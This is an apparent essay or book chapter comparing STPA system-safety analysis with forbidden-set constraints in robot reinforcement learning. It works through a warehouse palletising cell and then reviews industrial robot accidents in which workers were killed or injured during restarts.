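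These criteria rule out some natural candidates for the warehouse. "The gate switch sticks" describes a component, so it belongs later in the analysis as a possible cause. "The arm is moving" is a condition the warehouse needs. "The cell stands idle for an hour" leads to a loss here only because the stakeholders counted late deliveries as a loss.

"A person is within reach of an arm that can move" is much better, but it runs into trouble with the third criterion when somebody has to stand beside the arm to program it with a teach pendant. What the warehouse wants to prevent is that the arm moves when the person beside it has not agreed to this. The designers might therefore write:

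- H-1: A person is within reach of an arm or load that can move without that person's consent. [L-1]
- H-2: A box or part of the arm comes over or through the fence. [L-1, L-2]
- H-3: A pallet leaves the cell with a stack that can topple. [L-1, L-2]
- H-4: The cell stands idle for longer than the delivery schedule allows. [L-3]

The brackets link each hazard to its losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in their descriptions, since the word only restates what the description should explain.

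The analyst turns each hazard into a system constraint by inverting it. H-1 becomes SC-1, which requires that nobody be within reach of an arm or load that can move without that person's consent. If SC-1 is violated, a second constraint requires the cell to detect the person within reach of the arm and stop it before it makes contact. Neither constraint specifies a solution such as a scanner, lock or camera. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming one at this stage because the analyst may then overlook better ones.

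### The control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For the warehouse, the diagram would contain roughly the following.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Training, staffing, procedures, supply of locks | Output figures, injury log | How often people enter the cell, and whether they lock it out |
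| Supervisor | Daily target, work assignments | Pallet count, reports of stoppages | Who is working in the cell, and how long the job takes |
| Technicians | Stop, restart, lockout | Panel lights, the view through the fence | Whether anyone is inside, and whether the arm can move |
| Cell controller | Run and stop signals | Gate switch, buttons, fault signals | Whether the gate is closed and the cell is empty |
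| Learned policy | Joint movements | Cameras, joint sensors | Where the arm and boxes are, and how they will move |

Leveson and Thomas stress that a command shown in the diagram may not be followed. The diagram shows only that the system will have some way to send the command. For example, managers can order everyone to use locks, but people may still go in without them.

They also note that a drawing can expose flaws before the analysis begins, and this one does. The cell controller needs information about whether the cell is empty, but none of its feedback provides it. A technician at the panel relies on the view through the fence, which a full pallet can block. The managers rely on an injury log, but a good record could reflect luck rather than care.

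The developers who train the policy belong to the separate development hierarchy. They control the policy through the reward function, the forbidden set and the training simulator. To do this well, they need reports from warehouse staff about how the policy behaves there, and warehouse staff need to know what kinds of boxes the developers trained it on.

### Four ways to get "restart" wrong

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. The context is essential because restarting is not dangerous in itself.

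Leveson and Thomas ask that each entry state the real context rather than the controller's belief about it. "The technician restarts the cell while a colleague is within reach" is a proper entry. "The technician restarts the cell, mistakenly believing it is empty" includes one possible cause, and might lead the analyst to overlook a technician who knows somebody is inside and expects them to stay clear of the arm.

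STPA considers four types of unsafe control action. For a technician's restart command they look like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The technician does not restart an empty, cleared cell while deliveries are waiting. | H-4 |
| Given | The technician restarts the cell while a colleague is within reach of the arm. | H-1 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The technician restarts the cell when the colleague has finished but has not yet walked out. | H-1 |
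| | The technician restarts the cell before anyone has removed the fallen box, and the arm stacks the next box on top of it. | H-3 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The technician keeps holding a hold-to-run button after a colleague has stepped in. | H-1 |
| | The technician releases the button while the gripper still holds a box above the place where a colleague will kneel. | H-1 |

The first row is included only because the warehouse counts late deliveries as a loss. Leveson analyses a similar command, "power on" for a high-energy source behind a door, and marks the failure to give it as "Not Hazardous". The row is useful here because it shows a conflict. Avoiding H-4 is a reason to press restart quickly, which is how H-1 comes about.

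The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. The two entries in the table assume that restart is a hold-to-run button, which moves the arm only while somebody holds it down, perhaps slowly and for clearing a jam. If restart is a single press, the command cannot go on too long, so that entry stays empty and the corresponding danger appears under the stop command, as a stop given too late. The analysis therefore depends on the type of button, even when the label is the same.

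Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. That is plausible, since a command is either given or not, and if given it has a time and perhaps a duration. But this completeness doesn't cover the contexts, which the analyst still has to think of. Leveson credits Thomas with a procedure that helps, in which the analyst goes through every combination of the relevant process variables. Suppose the gate can be open, closed or unknown, and the cell can be occupied, empty or unknown. Restart is acceptable in only one of the nine combinations, when the gate is closed and the cell is empty. An ordinary gate interlock permits restart in three, because it checks only that the gate is closed.

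The high-energy example shows that a constraint may be safe only under a particular assumption about context. Leveson's constraint is that the power must be off whenever the door is not closed. The more obvious wording, "when the door is open", would be wrong because it leaves out the case in which the controller does not know the door's position. Leveson's wording suits the warehouse too. However, the example assumes for simplicity that nobody can be behind the closed door, since the door only covers the power source. A robot cell is large enough to walk into, so a designer who copied the constraints but overlooked this assumption would reproduce the cell in which the technician is hit.

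### Why somebody would press the button

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which are the ways an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. The analyst starts from the unsafe control action and works backwards through the control loop. The controller may have failed, its procedure or algorithm may be inadequate, it may have received an unsafe command from a higher-level controller, or its process model may be wrong. If the model is wrong, the analyst also has to explain why feedback did not correct it.

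A worker might restart the arm while a colleague is within its reach. In one scenario, the technician inside has not locked out the arm, because the job will take less than a minute and the procedure is vague about fallen boxes. A stack of boxes hides the technician from the panel. The worker outside sees a closed gate and no fault light. The supervisor is waiting for two more pallets, and the instructions on the panel are to shut the gate and press restart, so the worker presses it.

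Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list such factors separately. Although the list "no lock, poor visibility, time pressure" would be accurate, it would not show that the vague procedure and the hidden technician are usually harmless but become dangerous in combination.

Their example of a lockout procedure for aircraft maintenance shows how ordinary the causes can be. A worker may leave a component energised because the procedure did not specify it clearly enough, the worker's training was poor, or the worker thought someone else had already isolated it. Leveson finds the same kind of belief behind the loss of a Milstar satellite. A typing error in the data for the rocket's control software went unnoticed, partly because each group of developers thought another was testing the software with the real data.

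The analyst also looks for hazards that arise without any unsafe command. A correct command may never reach the motors, or the brakes may respond too slowly to a stop signal. The machine can also act as if it had received a command that nobody gave. OSHA's photobeam case is close to this. When the worker cleaned the reflector, the sensor restarted the robot without anyone pressing a button, so an analysis limited to the restart button would have missed the hazard.

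Leveson and Thomas give an example of what this step can find, from an aircraft factory where operators drive large automated vehicles that carry aircraft parts into a robotic cell. Eight specialists and a facilitator spent about 300 hours on the analysis over three weeks. They found that the design relied heavily on safety scanners to stop a vehicle before it hit someone. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed such scanners when malfunctions held up production. The vehicle would still drive with its scanners off, and the next operator would get no warning. The team discussed warning lights or a tone for disabled scanners, and motors that would sense when the vehicle was pushing against something.

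In this scenario, somebody has deliberately switched off the scanners, and the vehicle follows its driver's commands. The person most at risk is a later user whose process model still includes working scanners. The account does not cover whether the changes prevented any injuries.

### Which constraints fall on the policy

Each unsafe control action yields a constraint on a controller, again by inversion. The scenarios then add constraints on other people and equipment. The resulting list for the warehouse looks like this.

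| Who or what must comply | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Managers | Provide a lock and training for everyone who enters the cell, and collect reports of entries without a lock even when nobody was hurt. |
| Supervisor | Set a daily target that leaves time for lockout. |
| Technicians | Fit a personal lock before entering, and do not restart the cell while anyone is within reach. |
| Cell controller | Refuse a restart unless the cell is known to be empty. |
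| Learned policy | Place boxes so that the stack holds, and keep the speed of the gripper low enough that a lost box stays inside the fence. |
| Developers | State which box sizes and weights the policy was trained on. |

The policy does affect safety. Whether a stack holds depends on where the policy puts the boxes, and the speed limit is a geometric constraint that a safety filter can enforce. But none of the constraints that would prevent the restart accident apply to the policy, because it does not press the button, fit the lock or write the procedure.

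The designers could also have the policy help prevent this accident, by training it to keep the arm still whenever a camera shows a person within reach or by adding a filter after it that does the same. This would be worth having, but it would make the technician's safety depend on whether the cameras can see a person kneeling behind a stack of boxes and whether the network recognises that posture. How to allocate responsibility for preventing the accident is a design decision that STPA does not settle.

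Leveson's distinction between passive and active controls helps with the decision. A passive control protects by its presence or by a simple physical principle. For example, if the circuit for a high-power outlet runs through its door, opening the door breaks the circuit. An active control has to detect the danger, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. Stopping the arm when a camera detects somebody is an active control that relies on a neural network. A lock on the disconnect switch is much closer to a passive control. A person has to fit it, but after that it works regardless of what the policy has learned.

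An analyst should keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard already exists. STPA is a worst-case method, and Leveson and Thomas point out that safeguards may be absent, disabled or inadequate. In the warehouse, the cell controller should therefore block a dangerous restart even if everyone is supposed to use a lock.

### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

Engineers had methods for hazard analysis long before STPA, and still use them widely. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst goes through the components one at a time and considers how each can fail and what would follow. For the robot cell, these failures would include a gate switch stuck in the "closed" position, a burnt-out camera and a worn brake. Fault tree analysis instead starts with an event, such as "the arm strikes a person", and works back through combinations of causes. An AND gate in the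 tree means that all the causes below it are needed, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. With a probability for each basic cause, the analyst can calculate the probability of the event at the top.

The restart accident would be hard to find by checking each component, because no component fails. It could appear in a fault tree, under an AND gate that joins "a hidden person is behind a closed gate" and "somebody presses restart". Suppose each event happens in 1 of 100 entries to the cell. If they are independent, they coincide in 1 of 10,000 entries. But people press restart because they see a closed gate. If half the cases of a hidden person behind a closed gate lead to a restart, the events coincide in 1 of 200 entries, fifty times as often. An analyst can include this dependence in the tree only if they notice it.

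Leveson and Thomas see this as a general weakness of methods that divide a system into parts or events, analyse them separately and combine the results. Such methods assume that the parts behave the same alone as together and that no feedback loops connect them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists the kinds of cause that STPA can help anticipate, including flawed assumptions, missing design requirements, human confusion and interactions between systems. Such causes are difficult to express as the failure rate of a part.

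The difference between STPA and older methods is easy to exaggerate. Leveson says that searching for scenarios in STPA serves the same purpose as filling in a fault tree, but that STPA gives the analyst more guidance and considers more than failures. The guidance is valuable, but people still have to think of the scenarios. STPA also does not produce a probability, so it cannot determine whether a warehouse should spend money first on locks or on better brakes. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Because they developed and teach the method, their report needs to be checked against trials by others.

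### Both definitions use constraints

Constraints are as central to STAMP as they are to constrained reinforcement learning, so it would be a mistake to describe the disagreement between the two kinds of safety research as one between constraints and systems. Many of STAMP's constraints are geometric. Leveson's standard example is that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, and a control theorist could write this as a barrier function without changing its meaning.

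Constrained reinforcement learning takes the cost function and the limit as given, whereas STPA derives each constraint through an argument that others can check. For example, the rule that the cell controller must refuse a restart traces back to an unsafe control action, then to hazard H-1 and loss L-1. A reviewer can therefore see why the rule exists, and can also spot any loss that has no constraints attached to it. The list may still be incomplete, because the analyst may have missed a hazard or a context, but other people have something definite to criticise.

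A forbidden set constrains the states of a model, and usually only the agent has to comply. STPA, by contrast, assigns constraints to any person or component in the control structure, including the supervisor who sets the target. Many of these constraints concern information, such as who must know that a scanner is off.

STPA has its own gap, which geometric methods can help fill. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually capture physical relationships such as how close two components are. Under the warehouse analysis, nobody may be "within reach" of an arm that can move without their consent, but the analysis does not specify how many metres that is, how fast the arm can stop, or what to do if a sensor is off by 10 centimetres. Reachability analysis and barrier functions address these questions.

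Leveson's example of a mobile robot that inspects and waterproofs the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles contains both kinds of constraint. The first hazard listed is that the robot's base comes too close to people, the Shuttle or other objects, which a designer could translate almost directly into a forbidden set. The last is inadequate thermal protection. A robot could keep its distance from everything and still contribute to this hazard by overlooking a damaged tile, which could lead to the loss of the Shuttle and its crew.

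## Which hazards a forbidden set can leave out

A forbidden set and a list of system-level hazards both identify states to avoid, but it is hard to subtract one from the other to see what remains because they describe different things. A system-level hazard is a condition of the whole warehouse cell, including its people, locks and worn parts, while a forbidden set contains states of a model that represents only part of that condition.

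### The formal comparison

Let X be the set of full states of the cell. A full state x covers everything that matters to safety, such as where people are, what they have locked, which mode the arm is in and how worn its parts are. Nobody ever has a complete description of x, but an analyst can still reason about it. Let H be the hazardous states in X, let φ(x) be what the agent's model records when the full state is x, and let F be the forbidden set, which is a set of possible records. The missed hazards are

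M = {x ∈ H : φ(x) ∉ F}

The forbidden set F can leave out states in which the cell is hazardous but the agent's record satisfies the constraint. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a harmless state has a record in F.

Suppose only three facts matter, each either true or false: a person is within reach, the arm can move, and the gripper is close to the fence. This gives eight full states. Suppose also that the only hazard is H-1, a person within reach of an arm that can move without that person's consent, and that nobody has consented. Two of the eight states are then hazardous, one with the gripper close to the fence and one with it further away. The arm's model records the second and third facts but not the first, and F contains every record with the gripper close to the fence. F therefore catches the first hazardous state by luck and misses the second, in which the technician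 kneels at the pallet while the arm can move. It also causes false alarms in three states that are not hazardous.

Redrawing F to catch both hazardous states would not help much, because F would have to contain every record in which the arm can move, and then the arm could never work. In general, a designer can avoid both missed hazards and false alarms only if φ never maps a hazardous state and a harmless state to the same record.

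A missed hazard matters only if the cell can reach it, and designers often misjudge what the cell can reach. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of lessons from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that assumptions about a system can easily describe fewer behaviours than the real system can reach. The warehouse designers left people out of the record, so they didn't consider behaviours involving the technician, who could still be in the cell.

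### Five kinds of missed hazard

A constraint catches a hazardous state only if several conditions hold, and each can fail separately. The model needs an entry for whatever makes the state hazardous, the entry must have the right value, and F must include records with that value. The constraint must also bind whoever or whatever is in control, since otherwise the forbidden set in force is effectively empty. If the harm builds up gradually, the record must also include information about the past.

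| Kind | Definition | Example from the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | The model has no entry for something the hazard depends on, so a hazardous state and a harmless one have the same record. | The arm's record has no entry for people, and the arm moves towards a kneeling technician. |
| Misplaced boundary | The record is correct and has the necessary entries, but F is too small. | F keeps the gripper 20 cm from the fence, but the box it holds sticks out 30 cm. |
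| Wrong sensor reading | The model has the necessary entry, but its value is wrong or out of date. The correct value would lie in F. | A slipped joint sensor puts the gripper 30 cm from the fence when it is 10 cm away. |
| Mode or controller outside the constraint | The record would lie in F, but the constraint does not bind whoever or whatever is in control. | A technician steers the arm with a teach pendant that bypasses the safety filter, and swings a box over the fence. |
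| Accumulating harm | Every record is acceptable by itself, but the hazard depends on their total or their order. | Each hard stop is within limits, but a year of them cracks the bolts that hold the arm to the floor. |

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested the effect of a missing variable on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. The filter used a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded data how a scene responds to actions. One version used only ordinary camera images, and the other also used infrared. Over 20 trials, the version with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the camera-only version failed 85% of the time.

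A standard accuracy score would have hidden much of the difficulty of judging from ordinary images whether the wax was too hot. A simple classifier using those images was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. Kim and colleagues estimated that the images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 80% for infrared images.

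In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A camera can detect a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A forbidden state can therefore be visible to the camera even when a variable the filter needs to predict that state is missing.

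Kim and colleagues distinguish "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns", which helps separate a wrong reading from a missing variable. If a designer makes temperature a state variable and the thermometer is poor, the system can track how uncertain the temperature is. If a network learns its own state from images that do not show temperature, the state may contain nothing about temperature, and then the system cannot track that uncertainty. The person who walks towards the arm while the barrier filter treats them as stationary is also a missing-variable case, because the filter measured the distance correctly but had no variable for the person's speed.

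A reading can be wrong because it is old. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) points out that a geometric filter is out of date whenever its estimate of the hazard's position is. If the filter fits a shape to an obstacle only once, when the robot resets, the fit becomes wrong as soon as the obstacle moves.

A correctly placed boundary can also become wrong later, for example when worn brakes lengthen the arm's stopping distance. Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints*, use the term "hidden unsafe states" for states that a constraint wrongly classifies as safe, and give damage and unexpected changes in the environment as causes. They trained an estimator to find such states in a pendulum-balancing task with an imperfect safety monitor, and violations fell by 37%. They left open how to ensure that the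 estimator's set covers all the unsafe states.

An analyst should give a case one label for each repair it needs, and some cases need more than one. In the restart accident, the arm's record has no entry for the technician, and the colleague who presses restart is a controller that the arm's constraint does not bind. Adding the technician to the arm's record would fix the first problem, but the conveyor could still restart and push a box into the technician.

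Accumulating harm is technically a missing variable, because the full state includes the damage so far and the record does not. It has its own label because the remedy is memory, and the existing sensors may already supply all the necessary data. Suppose an arm's bolts last for 20,000 hard stops and the arm makes 80 a day. The bolts crack after 250 working days, but the arm's record looks the same on the last day as on the first. Constrained training could limit the total number of hard stops in each episode, but the count resets to zero when a new episode starts, while the damage to the bolts remains.

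In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) address this problem with a network that keeps a running summary of the past. They trained it on sequences labelled safe or unsafe, then gave its summary to the policy. A policy without the summary could not fully comply with a constraint that depended on history.

### Could a richer model express every hazard?

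A strong reply in defense of forbidden sets is that designers can add whatever the model leaves out. They can include the technician's position, the state of the lock, the operating mode and the wear on the bolts, until φ(x) is x. They can then set F = H, with a cost of 1 for every step in H, which leaves M empty. On this view, the five kinds of missed hazard are mistakes in using the framework, which can express anything a system safety engineer wants to say.

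The reply resembles Richard Sutton's well-known hypothesis that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and argued that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. They proved, for instance, that reward machines, which add a simple memory to the reward, and linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events over time, can each express a task that the other cannot.

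These results do not refute the defender, because Subramani and colleagues ask which objectives a formalism can express over a given set of states, and the defender is free to enlarge that set. It seems best to concede that a forbidden set can express any hazard that an engineer can define as a set of full states. But to prevent the hazard, somebody must also identify it, the system must sense it, and a controller must have the authority to stop it.

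The formula F = H does not help identify hazards, because nobody can write down H without already knowing what is hazardous. Like the critics whom Ray and colleagues answered, Low and Kumar see no reason why a safety cost should be easier to design than a reward. Learning from people's labels helps when people can recognize danger when they see it, but they can only label a dangerous case if it has been recorded and the recording shows what made it dangerous.

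A classical result in control theory makes the other two requirements precise. Ramadge and Wonham introduced supervisory control theory in the 1980s to study machines whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events. A supervisor observes some of these events and can disable some of them. The designer specifies the set K of event sequences to allow. K is controllable if the supervisor can disable every event that would turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. K is observable if the same decisions about what to disable are right for any two allowed sequences that look the same to the supervisor. Neither property implies the other. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) states the theorem that a supervisor allowing exactly K exists if and only if K has both properties.

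Let K be the rule that restart never happens while someone is inside the warehouse cell, and suppose that the cell controller detects the gate opening and closing but not people. In one sequence, the gate opens, a technician enters and the gate closes. In another, the technician also leaves before the gate closes. The controller detects the same events in both, but K requires it to disable restart after the first and allow it after the second. K is therefore not observable, so no supervisor can enforce exactly this rule.

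A scanner that detects everyone in the cell would make K observable. But if the restart button were wired directly to the motors, the controller could not disable it, so K would not be controllable and the scanner would not help. Even without the scanner, a controller that can disable restart could enforce a stricter rule by refusing every restart once the gate has opened. This would protect the technician but leave the cell idle, which is hazard H-4.

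An emergency stop gives the controller more authority because it lets the controller force the arm to halt, not just disable a restart. Tong and Cai extend the theory to this case and find that the supervisor is still limited by the information it has, since it must force the same events after any two sequences it cannot distinguish. They also show that there is generally no single least restrictive supervisor. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) draws a similar distinction in software security, describing models in which a monitor can observe certain actions but cannot prevent them. The cell controller can likewise observe a technician walking through an unlocked gate but cannot prevent it.

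Designers can express more hazards by adding variables to the model, but much of the difficulty then shifts to sensing, because each new variable needs a reliable source of values. Some relevant variables, such as whether the person beside a robot arm has consented to its moving, have no obvious sensor.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

The warehouse arm does one job in a fenced space, so its designers can hope to find most of the variables that matter. That is much harder for a robot that cooks, cleans and does repairs in people's homes. Sinha and colleagues, writing in September 2026, separate physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force, from semantic safety, which covers common-sense constraints about the world. Their examples of semantic mistakes include giving peanuts to a person with an allergy, letting a one-year-old have a whole blueberry, and covering a space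 heater with a blanket. In each case, a geometric description could give every object's position to the millimetre and still omit what makes the situation dangerous, such as the age of the person holding the blueberry.

They do not regard the two as cleanly separate, since semantic mistakes have physical consequences. They place hazards on two axes, by how much the judgement depends on context and by how long the harm takes to appear. A collision is low on both, since it depends relatively little on context and does harm at once. The first axis corresponds roughly to missing variables, since judging a strongly context-dependent hazard requires many variables that a geometric model lacks. The second overlaps with accumulating harm but also includes delayed harm from a single act, such as a blanket that catches fire an hour later.

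Two of the paper's other examples involve information missing from the robot's record. A robot that cannot smell needs a new sensor to tell that milk has spoiled before serving it. A robot that forgets it loosened a jar's lid may later pick the jar up by the lid. It can avoid this by remembering that it loosened the lid, without a new sensor.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is extremely hard to define a state space for both the physical and semantic aspects of a scene, and that listing the long tail of semantic constraints is "infeasible". Their argument is persuasive for a robot with open-ended tasks, because each new object, person and instruction can combine with the others. It is weaker for the warehouse cell, where the tasks and equipment are fixed.

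The claim is also compatible with Leveson and Thomas's advice to list no more than about seven to ten hazards, because their hazards are abstract. "The robot gives a person something that will harm that person" covers the peanuts, the blueberry and the milk. Engineers end up with the long list again when they try to turn that hazard into conditions a robot can check. A short list of hazards therefore helps engineers see what the constraints have to achieve, but they still have to write the constraints.

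### Why a model cannot be safe by itself

The restart accident also implies that engineers cannot establish that a cell is safe by testing the policy alone. Suppose two warehouse cells use the same trained policy, sensors and forbidden set, but technicians always lock out the arm before entering the first cell and have no locks for the second. Any test of the policy alone gives the same result for both, even though the second cell can reach hazardous states that the first cannot.

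In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on Leveson to argue that developers cannot make AI systems safe through choices about the model or algorithm alone, because safety emerges from how the technology, the people and the institutions around them interact. One example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the vehicle's control system was neither designed nor able to identify the crossing lorry, and that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. Dobbe suggests either making the vision system able to detect such vehicles or restricting its use to situations in which its errors cannot lead to a hazard, which would not require improving the model.

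Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the argument to the first International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts that defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this confuses safety with reliability, which a model can have by itself. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a highly accurate face-recognition system can help someone persecute a group of people. It is also not necessary, since flights remain safe even when aviation weather forecasts are wrong, because crews get updated measurements and have trained for sudden changes.

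Dobbe's claim is sound if it means that no property of a model is enough to make a system safe. But the 2025 brief concludes that nobody can make any claims about safety without the context of use, which seems too strong. If engineers prove that a robot arm never moves faster than 25 centimetres per second, the proof holds in every warehouse that meets its assumptions, and they can use it in each warehouse's safety argument. Dobbe's own earlier chapter recommends combining learning methods with guarantees from control theory.

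### What narrow constraints do better

The case for narrow constraints is that machines can enforce them and people can check them. For example, a filter can compute a minimum distance, and an engineer can test it. Hazard H-1 refers to a person's consent, which no filter can compute from a camera image.

A recent proof for robot arms shows that a narrow constraint can give a strong guarantee. Earlier barrier filters often protected only selected points on an arm, which did not rule out collisions on the surface between them. In *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026) chose sample points so that every point on the arm's surface is less than a distance ε from at least one of them, then enlarged every obstacle by ε. A sample point outside the enlarged obstacles is at least ε from the real ones, so no surface point less than ε away from it can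 be touching an obstacle. A filter therefore has to constrain only a finite number of points to keep the whole arm from hitting an obstacle.

Wilkinson and colleagues construct the barrier function by solving Poisson's equation over the free space, which gives a single smooth function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive between them. The filter then applies the barrier condition at every sample point. They ran this method in real time on a seven-joint arm with moving obstacles. The guarantee still depends on an accurate map and accurate motors. Using fewer sample points also makes ε larger, and the largest values they tried sometimes left the filter with no acceptable command. Within these limits, the method corrects a misplaced boundary, so better geometry can reduce the number of missed hazards.

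Such filters can also be fast. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an electric motor drive that checks commands every 150 microseconds, with the slowest calculation taking 28 microseconds. The paper proves that the filter keeps linear systems with convex constraints and bounded disturbances within their limits. No supervisor or safety committee could respond that quickly. Vision-language models' judgements are not yet a substitute, since *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes their free-form safety verdicts as too noisy and inconsistent for stable training.

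The narrow constraint is still necessary when a robot can reason more broadly about its task. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, notes that a robot following a sensible plan can still press too hard on someone, while an awkward plan can be physically safe if a lower-level controller limits the force. For example, a robot that knows not to serve peanuts still needs a limit on how hard it can push a plate into someone's hand.

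A proof about a filter establishes that φ(x) stays outside F. To conclude that the cell avoids a particular hazard, engineers also need to show that every state with that hazard has a record in F. For hazard H-2, a box or part of the arm coming over or through the fence, they might argue that no held box sticks out more than 30 cm from the gripper, so keeping the gripper at least 50 cm from the fence leaves a 20 cm margin. If a new supplier sends boxes that stick out 60 cm, this argument fails and a box can pass 10 cm beyond the fence, even though the filter works as before and its proof is still correct.

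## What industrial robot accidents show

The fence and gate switch of a conventional robot cell work much like a forbidden set, because they limit where people and moving machinery may be at the same time. Accident reports can show what happened to these limits when somebody got hurt. In some cases, the machine or a person violated a limit that was in force. In others, somebody bypassed a safeguard by going around it or switching it off. In still others, the safeguard's condition was met throughout and the accident happened anyway.

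The "record" in such a cell is whatever the controller senses, often only the position of a gate switch and the state of a few light beams.

### Two early deaths

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a Ford employee in Michigan, went to the third level of an automated parts store to investigate a malfunction. A transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. This account comes from the Michigan Court of Appeals opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Sullivan, 1987), a later dispute between Ford and Litton, the system's manufacturer. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, however, a robot's arm hit Williams in the head while he was retrieving a part from a storage bin. The two sources also give dates one day apart.

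Neither court that heard the dispute describes a fence or sensor that should have protected Williams, and the museum reports his family's claim that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Litton said Ford had agreed to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless a lockout system was on. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) wrote for the state's Supreme Court, which ruled on whether Litton could recover money from Ford and did not need to decide whether Litton's claim was true. A jury had already awarded $10 million against Litton, which settled for less without admitting negligence.

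The machine apparently had no geometric safeguard, and the alleged lapse concerned lockout. If the family was right, the accident involved a missing variable, because the machine had no information about people. Levin calls the machine "malfunctioning", so a component failure may also have contributed.

The evidence is much better for a die-casting accident in July 1984, because investigators from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, visited the plant about a month later. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a robot that took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them in a trimming press, in a 27-step cycle lasting about a minute. The operator, a 34-year-old with 15 years' experience, went inside the robot's range while it was running, possibly to clear scrap metal off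 the floor with an air hose. The rear of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later.

Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate stood in front of the robot, but they left a gap of 32 inches at one end and 19 inches at the other. The operator bypassed the interlock, either by walking through a gap or by climbing over or through the rails.

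The pole that pinned him was a safety device. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) describes it as a steel pole, 4 inches across, for restricting undesired arm movement. Neither account suggests that the arm went beyond the limit the pole set, so this geometric constraint was satisfied. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the pole created a lethal pinch point, which neither the operator nor the management had recognised, and they advise against such poles.

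This case can be classified as both a missing variable and a misplaced boundary. The robot's controller had no variable representing people. But the designers could also have prevented the death without detecting anybody, by keeping every part of the robot at least a body's width from fixed objects. The existing boundary kept the arm from swinging too far but allowed the rear of the robot to come too close to the pole.

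### Restarts with someone inside

An injury on February 5, 2019 shows how an interlock can be satisfied while a person is in danger. According to OSHA's abstract in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm then ruptured the worker's intestines. If the controller treated the closed door as sufficient, it did not check whether anyone was inside. The abstract does not explain why the worker closed the door or what set the arm moving.

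A Michigan State University summary describes a similar death in Michigan, of a worker who was kneeling in front of a parts rack when a transfer robot started. He had apparently come in through a gate that should have shut the robots down when it opened, but he had not put his own lock on the gate's interlock key. After the accident the gate was closed, the key was in place and the cell was in automatic mode.

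The death in Goseong, South Korea, in September 2026 is even closer to the warehouse example, because the robot was stacking goods on pallets. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), a Korean news report, bases its account on information from the police, the labour ministry and Ottogi, the food company whose affiliate runs the factory. Staff were testing how the machine loaded products for export when it developed a problem. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave the area. Nobody noticed that a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. When the machine restarted on September 21, it crushed his upper body, and he died four days later.

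The only safeguard the account mentions is the instruction to leave. It does not mention a fence, a gate switch or a scanner, so it is unclear whether anybody violated or bypassed a geometric safeguard. The restart procedure evidently took account of whether the area was empty, but the people who carried it out wrongly believed it was, which makes this a wrong reading. If the machine had no way to detect people, a variable was missing as well. Both labels are provisional because police and labour inspectors were still investigating when the account was published.

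A restart can also be reasonable when requested and become dangerous later. On March 29, 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robotic cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. According to OSHA's abstract, carried by The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker watched the three robots complete two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's pod. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, where a probe pierced the skull.

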